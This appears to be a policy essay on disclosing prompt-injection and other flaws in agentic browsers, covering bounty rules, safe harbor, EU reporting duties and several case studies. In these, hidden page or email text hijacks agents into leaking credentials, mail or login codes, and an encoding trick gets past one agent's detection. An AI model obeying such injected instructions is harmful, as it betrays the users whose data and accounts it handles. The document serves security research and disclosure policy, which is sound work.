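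Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents, yet only 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports about such content. Vendors and academics concentrated on technical attacks. The database relies on journalists and volunteers, who are more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than covert data theft. The sampled incidents also predate the launch of Atlas. The comparison therefore gives little idea of how much harm browser agents do.

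Vendors were often slow to accept reports about flaws that academics had already shown. The first academic paper on model extraction appeared in 2016, but no vendor put the attack in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The gap was much shorter for prompt injection. Piao and colleagues say the software company Asana accepted reports about it in 2020, but this looks like an error, since the term "prompt injection" came into use only in 2022.

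### Reasons for refusing a report

Eight vendors excluded AI flaws that had no demonstrable impact, and seven excluded behaviour they regarded as expected. Five cited poor reproducibility, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they could not fix the problem directly. These reasons make more sense for a chatbot, where a user who elicits bad text harms nobody else, than for an agent that can open a mailbox.

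The survey's title comes from Google's version of the argument about expected behaviour. In its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as they stood in March 2025, Google explained that abuse risks often come with a product's features, so the right response may be to add protections and keep the feature. Google still accepted reports of abuse risks under those rules. It was explaining why the remedy differs from an ordinary repair, which is no reason to reject a report. Users of an agentic browser expect the agent to read a page, but not to send a login code to a stranger.

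The demand for measurable impact is reasonable, and reports of hijacked agents can often meet it. Google rejected jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker and the victim are different people, and the theft of an email is easy to demonstrate. The demand works less well for the attack described by Zendel and colleagues, in which an invented safety hazard makes an agent steer its user away from honest businesses. This attack doesn't alter any accounts, and much of the loss falls on companies that may have no dealings with the browser vendor.

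Reproducibility is a problem because a language model may obey an injected instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next. Unreliable attacks are still useful to attackers. If hidden text on a popular page hijacks one agent in ten, a thousand visits produce about a hundred victims. The vendor has a better reason to prefer reliable attacks, which is that they make its repairs easier to test. Suppose it wants less than a 5 per cent chance that the attack would fail every test even if the repair had done nothing. If the attack used to work half the time, five failed attempts in a row are enough, assuming that the attempts are independent. If it worked one time in ten, the vendor needs 29, which is more work but can be automated.

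The claim that no direct fix exists is strongest for the model alone. In its security bounty rules as of November 2025, OpenAI argued that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". A browser vendor can also change what surrounds the model. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, concedes that exposure to web content leaves Chrome's planning model inherently vulnerable to injection, then describes defences outside that model. A separate model that does not see the raw page checks each proposed action, the browser limits which sites the agent can use, and the agent is meant to ask the user before buying something or sending a message. When an attack gets past one of these defences, Google has a specific defence to repair.

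GitHub explained that it accepted a low risk in exchange for usability. A vendor can make that judgement about a feature whose effects it knows, but not easily about an agentic browser, because the possible loss depends on which accounts each user has open.

### What the larger companies accept now

OpenAI has changed its position since the survey. Its security bounty had excluded issues with the content of prompts and responses unless the researcher could show that they also had a verifiable effect on a service's security. In March 2026 it opened a separate safety bounty, which accepts attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks a victim's agent, including a browser agent, and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information (OpenAI, 2026). The attack must work at least half the time. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, apart from occasional private campaigns on specific risks, such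 as biological ones.

A report that OpenAI accepts may still leave no public record. Security teams track known flaws by their CVE numbers, which identify entries in a shared public catalogue. Under a policy published in November 2025, jailbreaks and other unsafe model behaviour receive no CVE number, and flaws on OpenAI's own servers generally don't receive one (OpenAI, 2025). If OpenAI repairs an agent on its servers, a customer's security team may find no entry in the catalogue showing that the agent had been unsafe.

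Google opened a dedicated AI reward programme in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* listed prompt injection among the exclusions, while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* listed it among the flaws covered. They could both be correct if Google excludes injections that only change what a model writes for the person who typed them. Both articles say the top category covers attacks that modify a victim's account or data, and SecurityWeek adds that leaks of sensitive information without the user's approval also qualify.

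The rules for Chrome are clearer. In December 2025 Parker announced rewards of up to $20,000 for breaches of the agent's security boundaries. According to The Hacker News (2025), such breaches include indirect prompt injections that cause unconfirmed actions, take data without giving the user a real chance to refuse, or bypass a defence that should have stopped the attack. Google has since overhauled the programme, and SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reported lower payouts for Chrome in 2026, so the $20,000 maximum may be out of date.

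Microsoft rates a prompt injection Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data or perform privileged actions in that user's name without the user doing anything, and Important if the user has to click. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, covers Copilot Mode in the Edge browser. It excludes injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker, and Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's model to OpenAI. Microsoft may also decline to pay for a whole category of flaw while it investigates broad mitigations. Taken literally, this exception could cover most prompt injections, although Microsoft lists awards for them.

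Anthropic stood out in the 2025 survey for seeking reports on the safety of its models. Piao and colleagues link its expanded bounty to a belief that safeguards improve with attention. OpenAI's stated reason at the time for excluding model flaws was less hopeful. Perplexity has accepted a report of indirect prompt injection at least once, when it treated Brave's first report on Comet as a flaw to repair.

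### Proof of harm to a victim

The rules at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have converged on a similar standard, which is harm to someone other than the attacker. Google (2023) published an early version of this standard when it extended its rewards to AI. It accepted reports of prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or assets. It accepted reports of tampering with a model itself only if the model's output then changed "the state of a victim's account or data". Current rules also cover leaks that change nothing.

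This standard pushes researchers to build more of the attack before reporting it. If a browser agent obeys hidden text on a web page, that is already evidence of a weakness, but it may not count until the researcher has made the agent open a mailbox, find something private and send it out. OpenAI also requires the whole sequence to work at least half the time. On a strict reading, the completed theft on Atlas is the only one of Roesner and Kohlbrenner's results that would meet the standard.

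Microsoft may also pay more when a researcher uses a successful prompt injection to leak information. For a Critical flaw in the category that includes prompt injection, it pays $2,000 for a low-quality report and $8,000 for a high-quality one. It pays up to $12,000 for Critical information disclosure, and a report that fits several categories receives the highest single award.

Companies have a good reason to ask for proof. Google reported in July 2026 that Chrome had received more bug reports by March than in all of 2025, as the use of AI tools to find flaws surged. A working demonstration helps engineers quickly recognise the serious reports, and they can run it again after a repair.

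However, the researcher has then created a finished attack, which someone could steal or the researcher could later publish. The researcher can limit the danger by giving the working version only to the vendor, since a public post need not meet the bounty's standard of proof. Vendors could also ask for less proof. Chrome's reward for bypassing a defence is a useful model if Google accepts evidence that the defence failed without a demonstration of every later step.

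### What safe harbor covers

Safe harbor is a company's promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI and in 18 per cent of the others. Researchers who test products from the 96 companies without a reporting channel have no such policy to rely on.

A company can offer safe harbor for research on flaws it doesn't pay for. In its November 2025 rules, OpenAI refused to reward jailbreaks but offered safe harbor to people who studied them under its policy. They had to use only their own accounts and stay within the systems OpenAI had opened to testing. If they came across someone else's data, they had to stop, report it and delete their copies.

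Researchers also had to keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. The 90 days were only a target, so a researcher who published on day 91 without permission could not be sure of remaining protected. The CVE policy of the same month has no fixed limit. OpenAI asks researchers to stay silent while it works on a fix, and offers to agree a disclosure date once it has a solution or "sufficient mitigation". With prompt injection, OpenAI and the researcher may disagree for a long time about what is sufficient.

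A safe harbor binds only the company that offers it. A promise from Perplexity could not have stopped Reddit or Google from objecting to Brave's use of their services in its demonstration. OpenAI's safety bounty requires tests of the connections between agents and outside tools to respect the terms of any third party. A company also cannot promise that prosecutors will not bring a case, or waive the claims of a bystander whose messages the test exposed.

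### Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

Companies can change their own policies, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of hardware and software, imposes legal reporting duties. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has had to send a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must also inform affected users. These duties apply to products already on sale.

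Agentic browsers appear to fall under the Act, which lists browsers among its "important" products. The Act also covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed and that the product needs to work, so it should normally cover the servers behind a vendor's own agent. It is less clear whether it covers a model that the vendor rents from another company. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and makes no exception for weaknesses in a model. A vendor that excludes prompt injection from its bug bounty could therefore still have to report an attack that uses it.

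Brave's discovery would not have triggered the reporting duty. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission, so a researcher's test on their own accounts does not count. If criminals copied the attack after publication, the vendor would have to report it once it became aware. From 11 December 2027 the Act will also require manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. This should oblige some of the 96 companies without a reporting channel to open one if they sell covered products in the EU.

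## How disclosure works when several companies share a flaw

Coordinated disclosure of a flaw in one company's product takes five steps. The researcher finds out who can fix the flaw, reports it privately, agrees on an embargo, retests the product after the repair, and publishes. Each step gets harder when the same attack works on several products, because the companies are often rivals, work at different speeds, and may not answer.

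### Where the process breaks

A researcher who hijacks one agentic browser may need to contact its vendor, the model provider and the operator of a website that the attack passes through. If the attack also works on five other browsers, the list can grow to a dozen organisations, each with its own form and rules about scope. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filing one flaw with a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

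Agreeing on an embargo is harder when several vendors share a flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that each of six vendors has a 70 per cent chance of finishing a repair within 90 days. If those chances are independent, the chance that all six finish in time is only about 12 per cent (0.7⁶). The researcher can extend the embargo for the slowest vendor, which keeps every user uninformed, or publish while some products are still open to attack. Publishing on each product as its vendor finishes doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can learn from the first account what to try on the other products.

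The vendors' interests also diverge during the embargo. A company that has fixed the flaw loses little from publication and may gain customers from rivals that have not, while a company far from a fix would rather wait. The risk of a leak also grows with each recipient, as Dan Kaminsky found in 2008 when he tried to coordinate many vendors in secret.

Retesting takes longer with more products, and the products change in the meantime. Google added a new browsing mode to Chrome while Roesner and Kohlbrenner were running their experiments on seven browsers. In their early trials, Atlas without its agent mode sometimes included text from embedded pages in its summaries, but in the main experiments it consistently left that text out. A published comparison therefore describes each product as it was when tested, which may be months before anyone reads it.

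### Seven cases compared

The table compares seven disclosures from 2025 and 2026, including two discussed earlier, one from Roesner and Kohlbrenner and one from Trail of Bits. LayerX published an attack it calls BioShocking, which persuades an agent that it is playing a game with its own rules and then gets it to hand over login credentials. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam to all your WhatsApp* covers findings Zenity presented at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability* covers a dispute between Perplexity and SquareX, a browser security firm.

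The other two are academic studies of agents that operate a web browser. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that finds injection attacks automatically, and *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of nine payload types on four agents.

| Researchers | Who they told, and when | Replies | Fixes | What they published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
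| Roesner and Kohlbrenner | Seven browser vendors, more than 60 days before publication | Brave, Google and Microsoft engaged; OpenAI and apparently Perplexity declined; Anthropic and Mozilla silent | None reported | Product names, test prompts and test pages |
| Trail of Bits | The affected vendors; no date given | Declined to coordinate | None reported | Working exploits, without product names |
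| LayerX | Perplexity, 20 October 2025; OpenAI, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma, 30 October; Anthropic, 26 January 2026 | Perplexity closed the report; Fellou, Genspark and Sigma silent | OpenAI's worked; Anthropic's failed | Product names and the stages of the attack, by 24 June 2026 |
| Zenity | OpenAI, January 2026; no dates reported for four other companies | OpenAI called prompt injection an active area of research | OpenAI strengthened Atlas's protections | Demonstrations in August 2026 |
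| SquareX | Perplexity, 4 November 2025 | None, according to SquareX; a request for access, according to Perplexity | Perplexity disabled the feature after publication | An account and a video, 19 November 2025 |
| Syros and colleagues | Browser Use, Agent-E and Mozilla; no date given | No response on the reported issues by 16 June 2026 | None; the issues remained open | A paper and the attack-finding tool |
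| Shapira and colleagues | OpenAI, Browser Use, OpenOperator and Do Browser, before submitting the paper | Browser Use said protection needs several layers | None reported | The types of payload, with examples |

No published account of these cases shows that every affected company had a working fix before publication. The cases are a poor guide to how often disclosure fails, since disputes attract more attention than quiet repairs. But they do show that researchers who attack several agents should plan for some products to remain unrepaired when the embargo ends.

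### Seven vendors and one paper

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, reported their findings to the vendors while submitting their paper. They say on their public Q&A page that Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include "a full end-to-end prompt injection attack".

The accounts differ on Perplexity. The paper lists it with Anthropic and Mozilla among the companies that had not replied. The University of Washington later reported that Perplexity, like OpenAI, had declined. The question-and-answer page lists Firefox under both responses, and the entry for having declined should probably read Perplexity.

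OpenAI turned down the researchers' report of a missing barrier between websites because they had not also built a realistic attack on the model. That reason is awkward because Atlas was the only product on which they had completed a theft. They had used a simplified injection because other teams had already shown that injections work, and they wanted to know what a browser would let a hijacked agent do.

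The notice period was shorter than the customary 90 days, but a longer one would probably have changed little. Three or four of the seven vendors were not engaging at all, and according to the university's account, there is no clear way to fix the flaw without limiting what the agents can do. Roesner and Kohlbrenner argued that others had already identified the weakness in principle, so attacks were likely with or without their paper.

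The researchers could at least help users. They warn on their page particularly against Anthropic's extension, because of how much it can do to a web page, and describe the agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but safer. Users can act on that comparison even if no vendor fixes anything. Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the research through gifts. The researchers disclosed this and released their test pages, so sceptical readers can repeat the comparison.

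### Fixes that arrive at different times

LayerX had reported BioShocking to five of the six vendors by the end of October 2025. It told the sixth, Anthropic, on 26 January 2026, 98 days after it told Perplexity, and gives no reason for the gap. If LayerX had set a 90-day deadline from its first report and published on 18 January, users of Anthropic's extension would have faced a public attack that Anthropic had never heard of. A researcher who finds another affected product during an embargo has to give its vendor some time too, which delays the warning to everyone else.

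LayerX in fact waited much longer. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026), which covered the attack, appeared on 24 June, about eight months after the October reports and five months after the report to Anthropic. By then, according to LayerX, only OpenAI had fixed the problem. Perplexity had closed its report without acting, three smaller vendors had not replied, and Anthropic's attempted patch had failed.

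The case for publishing at that point is strong, because three vendors had said nothing for most of a year and their users had no other way to learn of the danger. Anthropic, however, had responded and was apparently trying to fix the flaw. LayerX's table of results showed attackers that the patch did not work and gave them the stages of an attack they could adapt. LayerX might have treated Anthropic more fairly by giving it a short final deadline after the failed retest and publishing on the others meanwhile. But the same attack worked on all six products, so an article about the other five would have exposed Anthropic's users anyway.

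The statuses come from LayerX, which sells protection against such attacks. Mascellino asked the vendors for comment, but the article contains no replies. A vendor might say that it had examined a report marked "Closed / ignored" and found it out of scope.

Zenity reported its findings on Atlas to OpenAI in January 2026 and presented them in August. OpenAI told reporters that it had strengthened Atlas during the year and that the same protections now cover the browsing features in its ChatGPT app. The timing limited how much Atlas users could be harmed, because OpenAI was about to close the browser on 9 August. It protected ChatGPT app users less, because the app may have inherited any remaining weaknesses along with the protections.

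The same study found more than 20 security issues in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. According to Gulf News, the researchers considered Atlas the best protected of the tools they tested and found others easier to compromise, but the Atlas demonstration drew the headlines. A reader who switched from Atlas to another browser because of the WhatsApp attack could easily have ended up with a less secure one. The fairest remedy is to publish the comparison between products as prominently as the attack on Atlas.

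### Leaving out the product names

Trail of Bits said it did not name the browsers it had attacked because their vendors had declined coordinated disclosure and because the design flaws affect agentic browsers broadly. The second reason has some merit, since naming the products might lead readers to switch to others with the same flaws.

Anonymity is harder to justify for a vendor that refuses to take part in coordinated disclosure. A vendor that takes part gives the researcher information and a repair date, and in return gets some influence over what the researcher publishes and when. A vendor that refuses gives neither. If it still stays anonymous, it fares better than Perplexity, which cooperated but whose browser Brave named anyway.

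Leaving the browsers unnamed did little to hinder attackers either. Trail of Bits printed the full text of several payloads, and there are so few agentic browsers that an attacker could try them all in an afternoon. Users lost the most from the omission, because they learned that some browsers would leak their data but not whether theirs was one of them. Naming the products and withholding the payloads would have served users better, although Trail of Bits may have thought that engineers at other companies needed the examples to test their own agents.

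Trail of Bits also earns money by auditing software for companies such as Perplexity, so it has a commercial reason to avoid embarrassing vendors. Nothing in the post suggests that this is why it left some vendors unnamed, but it could remove the doubt by saying whether any of them were clients.

### Perplexity's dispute with SquareX

SquareX's finding concerned only one company, Perplexity, so it should have been easier to handle. Perplexity's Comet browser had two built-in extensions that users could not see in its extension list or switch off. SquareX found that one of them could run commands on the user's computer through an interface with little documentation. An attacker who gained control of Perplexity's website or the extension could take over the computer. SquareX demonstrated this by loading a malicious extension that imitated one of Perplexity's and launched ransomware.

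According to Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*, SquareX notified Perplexity on 4 November 2025 and published 15 days later, saying it had received no reply. Perplexity then disabled the interface in an unannounced update.

Perplexity called the work "fake security research". It pointed out that the person in the video had switched on developer mode and installed the malicious extension by hand, which an ordinary victim would have to be tricked into doing. It also said that users must consent before Comet can run local commands, and described the update as a precaution. SquareX replied that loading the extension by hand was only a convenient way to show what the interface allowed, and that other methods would require the victim to do less. It said that it had never seen a consent request during its tests, and that outside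 researchers had reproduced the attack.

The two companies also contradict each other about the report itself. Perplexity told SecurityWeek that it could not open SquareX's bug report and that SquareX had not responded to its request for access. If so, Perplexity had 15 days' notice of a document it could not read, but if SquareX is right, Perplexity ignored a serious warning until the press called. An outsider cannot settle this without the correspondence. Researchers can prevent the same dispute by starting the embargo only when someone at the company confirms that they have read the report, and by trying a second channel before publishing.

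The dispute about severity is easier to judge because the two companies' claims are compatible. Perplexity was right that SquareX's demonstration did not show that an attacker could break into Comet remotely, but a hidden interface this powerful does make every user depend on Perplexity's own security, as SquareX argued. Perplexity disabled the interface, which suggests that Comet could work without it.

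Perplexity also objected to publication itself. Its spokesperson said that the report would prompt many people to try attacks and that Perplexity would have failed its users if even one succeeded. Publishing does carry that risk, and 15 days is a short time given the risk. But the feature was still active when SquareX published, and it disappeared soon afterwards, so users did gain something from the publicity.

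### The browser's flaw or the model's

Perplexity could fix the flaw SquareX found by switching off one of its own features. But with prompt injection, the browser vendor can argue that the model should have ignored the hidden instruction, the model provider can argue that the browser should not have let the agent act on it, and both are usually right. Under its bounty rules, Microsoft sends researchers to OpenAI with flaws in OpenAI's model. This works only if the researcher can tell where the flaw lies.

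Roesner and Kohlbrenner recorded what each agent did and did not do, but they could not always tell whether the browser had prevented an action or the model had refused it. Firefox was an exception, because the user can see the text it sends to the model. That text leaves out embedded pages, so the model has nothing to leak from them, and the researchers saw no difference when they replaced Claude with ChatGPT. Claude could read embedded pages in Anthropic's Chrome extension, so the browser's design clearly made the difference.

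Syros and colleagues could better separate the model's influence from the agent's because their agents were open to inspection and ran in a simulated web. They made five attempts at each of three attacks in every setting. First they kept the agent, Browser Use, and changed the model on a discussion forum. Their results add up to 10 complete attacks in 15 attempts with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 7 with its GPT-4o and 9 with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Then they kept GPT-4o and changed the agent on a site for hosting code. Of 15 attempts against each agent, 3 succeeded against Browser Use and 7 against Agent-E.

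The samples are small enough that chance could explain these differences, but Syros and colleagues also found a plausible cause for the second one. Agent-E divides the work between a planner and a component that operates the browser. The planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded, so it cannot detect that an attacker has hijacked the other component. Browser Use plans and browses in one loop, and it sometimes recovered halfway through an attack. Reporting the problem to only one company would leave part of it unfixed, because only Agent-E's developers can change how its parts communicate and only OpenAI can train GPT-4o to resist injections better.

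### Whether to tell the model provider

Syros and colleagues told the developers of Browser Use and Agent-E about the specific attacks they had found. They also told Mozilla, which develops the simulated web and employs two of the paper's authors, but not OpenAI or Alibaba. They reasoned that indirect prompt injection is a known class of threat that both companies have studied publicly, and not the kind of software flaw that warrants a CVE number. They regarded the automated tool, rather than the threat, as their contribution.

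There is a good case for this decision. Telling OpenAI that its model sometimes obeys hidden instructions would give it no new information, and a security team that receives hundreds of such messages may overlook the one that matters. Neither agent had a dedicated defence against injection, so the agents' developers had the most obvious fixes to make. Alibaba could not have updated the copies of Qwen3-32B already in use, because it had released the model for anyone to download.

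But that argument would also have excused not telling the developers of Browser Use and Agent-E, who could have read about prompt injection too. Syros and colleagues told them anyway because the specific attacks were new. The researchers say they found 44 new attacks and some strategies that earlier work had missed, including three in which an instruction on one website led the agent to do damage on another. If those examples were worth sending to the agents' developers, they were probably worth sending to the companies that train the models, which could use them as test cases. CVE numbers are for cataloguing flaws, so whether a flaw deserves one has little bearing on who could use the information.

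Shapira and colleagues, at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, reported their findings to OpenAI and to the makers of the other three agents. The case for telling OpenAI was especially clear because it made one of the four agents, Operator. OpenAI had trained Operator's model specifically to resist this kind of attack, and the team found that an injection's writing style affected how often Operator raised a warning. A model provider can act on such a finding and is unlikely to get it from a general discussion of the threat.

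The two teams may have disagreed less than their decisions suggest. Shapira and colleagues also ran Browser Use with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and reported success rates of 80 to 100 per cent, with 20 attempts for each combination of payload and model. They do not list Google among the companies they notified. It looks as though both teams notified the makers of the agents they attacked, and one team told OpenAI because OpenAI had made one of those agents.

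A sensible rule would be for researchers to tell the model provider whenever their tests reveal something about the model that the provider could not already have read, such as a difference between models or a safeguard that failed. One more email takes little effort. The provider need not have a say in when the work is published, particularly if the agent's developer can reduce the danger without the provider's help. In its reply to Shapira and colleagues, Browser Use named two ways to do this: restricting the agent to approved websites and giving it accounts with few privileges.

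### One report for every affected company

In 2025 Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel and colleagues proposed a more general remedy. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes its three parts. Researchers would describe flaws on a standard report card, borrowed from software security, so that companies could reproduce them and decide which to handle first. Companies would offer safe harbor and promise not to ban researchers' accounts. A Disclosure Coordination Center would collect and share information about known flaws and developers' responses, and pass reports to every affected provider.

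The centre would help most with attacks like BioShocking. LayerX had to find, contact and follow up with six vendors on its own. It reached Anthropic three months late, and three small companies never answered. Such a centre could have sent the report to all six on the same day, asked other vendors whether their agents had the same weakness, and tried several contacts at any company that didn't reply.

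Longpre and others have since built part of this system. *FLARE-AI* (2026) surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting flaws and found recurring problems, such as researchers not knowing where to send a report and recipients rarely sharing reports with others affected. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and released an open-source reporting tool on 1 July 2026.

The person filing a report first answers a few questions that determine the type of problem. They must complete six fields and can complete up to 30, and the tool shows only those that fit the case. It then produces a file in a standard format that other software can read and suggests which developers, coordinating bodies and incident databases should receive it, but the reporter decides. If a flaw involves child sexual abuse material, which is illegal to possess or send, the tool directs the reporter to the proper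 authorities and does not accept the material.

The tool is still a demonstration. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them, and that other reporters must download the file and send it themselves. It saves a researcher some typing, but it would not yet have reached all the vendors in LayerX's table. A reporting form also cannot provide the legal protection that the 2025 proposal asked companies to offer.

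Forwarding a report is also only the second of the five steps. Even if 12 companies receive the same report at once, someone still has to agree on a date with them, retest their repairs and decide what to do about any that refuse. A tool that only forwards reports could even make matters worse, because more people would know about the attack without being bound by an embargo.

CERT/CC already does this kind of coordination for ordinary software through the VINCE platform. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* says that FLARE-AI connects to VINCE. University staff will review reports that arrive this way and, where they see a need, arrange disclosure among the vendors and the companies that build on their products. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notices, which would give a customer's security team a record that OpenAI's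 policy often doesn't provide.

The US government has also chosen VINCE as the entry point for a national clearing house for software vulnerabilities, although Cybersecurity Dive reports that the government has said very little about how it will work. The same staff may then have to divide their attention between reports about AI agents and flaws in all other software. CERT/CC can ask a silent vendor to respond, as LayerX did, and may get an answer more often because of its long record. A vendor that regards prompt injection as out of scope can still decline.

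## Whether to keep quiet about flaws that cannot be fully fixed

The argument for an embargo is that it gives the vendor time to fix the flaw. If no fix is possible, silence keeps users unaware of the risk and may not benefit them. OpenAI answered Zenity's report on Atlas by calling prompt injection an active area of research, which leaves an embargo with no clear end date.

### Bargury's argument

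Michael Bargury's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) gives a five-step argument against the custom of reporting prompt injections privately.

1. Security teams protect one another by sharing what they learn, even when their companies compete.
2. Nobody can fix prompt injection. When a vendor blocks one prompt, researchers find another that works, often on the same day.
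3. A vendor that calls the flaw "fixed" therefore misleads its customers, because an attacker who takes over the agent can still do anything the agent can do.
4. The vendor chooses how much power to give an agent, and users have to live with the risk. They can't judge that risk without vivid examples, and vendors won't hold back powerful features without public scrutiny.
5. A successful injection is a demonstration of this risk, so researchers should share it openly and quickly, as they share malware.

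Bargury makes an exception for faults in an agent's architecture. A vendor can make a risky design choice without realising it, and a private report gives the vendor a chance to correct the mistake.

Bargury co-founded Zenity and is its chief technology officer, according to a press release from the company's research arm, Zenity Labs, so he shares its interest in selling protection for agents. But people with different interests have also said that prompt injection may be impossible to eliminate.

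The argument is less convincing when it moves from "nobody can remove the weakness" to "waiting protects nobody". That follows only if the vendor can do nothing useful during the wait. Even then, researchers could warn the public about the danger without publishing every prompt that works.

### Whether anyone can solve prompt injection

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models offer no such separation, so he concluded that prompt injection may never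 be "totally mitigated", and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) said that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The admission carries some weight because OpenAI was selling a browser agent at the time. It also lowers expectations, which helps a company that anticipates more reports.

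According to the same post, OpenAI had trained a language model to search for injections that worked on Atlas, which found a new class of attack. OpenAI then retrained the agent to resist it, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and released the update to all Atlas users. Afterwards it published a demonstration in which a hostile email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's boss. OpenAI thus treated this class of attack as worth fixing before publication, even though it did not expect to eliminate prompt injection.

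Measured success rates have since fallen a long way. The results below are from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The test used 129 web environments containing attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts in each. "Auto mode" adds one check on the content that reaches the model and another on the actions it proposes. All the models wrote out their reasoning before acting.

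| Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Environments breached without safeguards | Environments breached with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 |

Attackers breached more than half the environments when Mythos 5 ran without safeguards, but none when it ran with auto mode. This suggests that vendors can prevent many breaches with safeguards around a model, even if the model is still easy to mislead.

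The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* drew a stronger conclusion than these figures support. Even if the 129 environments were a random sample of everything an agent might meet, zero breaches would be compatible with a true breach rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. Anthropic also tested its own product, and it gave no browser results for users who have the check on incoming content but not auto mode. PromptArmor, which has its own interest in the subject, claims in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark to have successfully attacked leading models from every provider.

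Results also differ between companies. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a large public competition to hijack AI agents, and the security company Gray Swan has since used it to build a harder benchmark with government institutes and model developers. Anthropic reports that on this benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The set of attacks was fixed, and Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

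An attack is much more likely to succeed if the attacker can repeat it. VentureBeat reported that a single attack on an agent using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to operate a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Within 200 attempts the figure was 78.6 per cent, and safeguards reduced it only to 57.1 per cent. Anthropic argues that real attackers rarely get so many tries, because they do not know the target's set-up and risk detection. That argument is weaker for a browser that anyone can download. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes setting up one account as attacker and another as victim, and refining an attack on Comet until it worked reliably. An attacker could practise in the same way and then need only one attempt on the real target.

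Bargury's claim that nobody can fix prompt injection therefore still holds, if "fix" means eliminate. His claim that blocking attacks does little for users now looks less convincing, at least for vendors that defend against whole classes of attack and check what the agent does.

### Sharing injections like malware

Bargury points out that researchers do not report each new piece of malware privately to Microsoft or Apple. They share it publicly, "or rather its hash", which is a short string of characters computed from the file. Security software can use the hash to recognise an identical file, but it is of almost no use to attackers because nobody can rebuild the file from it.

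A hash of an injection would be nearly useless, because an attacker could change the hash by adding a comma to the text, and the injection would probably still work. To share an injection usefully, a researcher has to share the text itself, which attackers can copy.

Recipients also differ in how they can use what is disclosed. Makers of security software can add detection for a malware sample to products already running on their customers' computers. An agentic browser's vendor controls most of its defences, so a customer who learns of a new injection usually can't update them to block it. A company can put a filter between its agents and the web, but OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one is like recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

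David C likewise warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus, a general-purpose agent, recognised a hidden instruction in an email and warned its user. When researchers at Salt Labs disguised an instruction in an unusual encoding, Manus ran it before warning the user. Manus has since blocked that technique.

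A larger collection of attack samples may not help much even when a vendor uses it to retrain a model. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) covers an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One produced 7,132 working injections and the other 4,282. They retrained the model separately on each collection, then tried three attacks new to both versions. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the version trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other version in 11.

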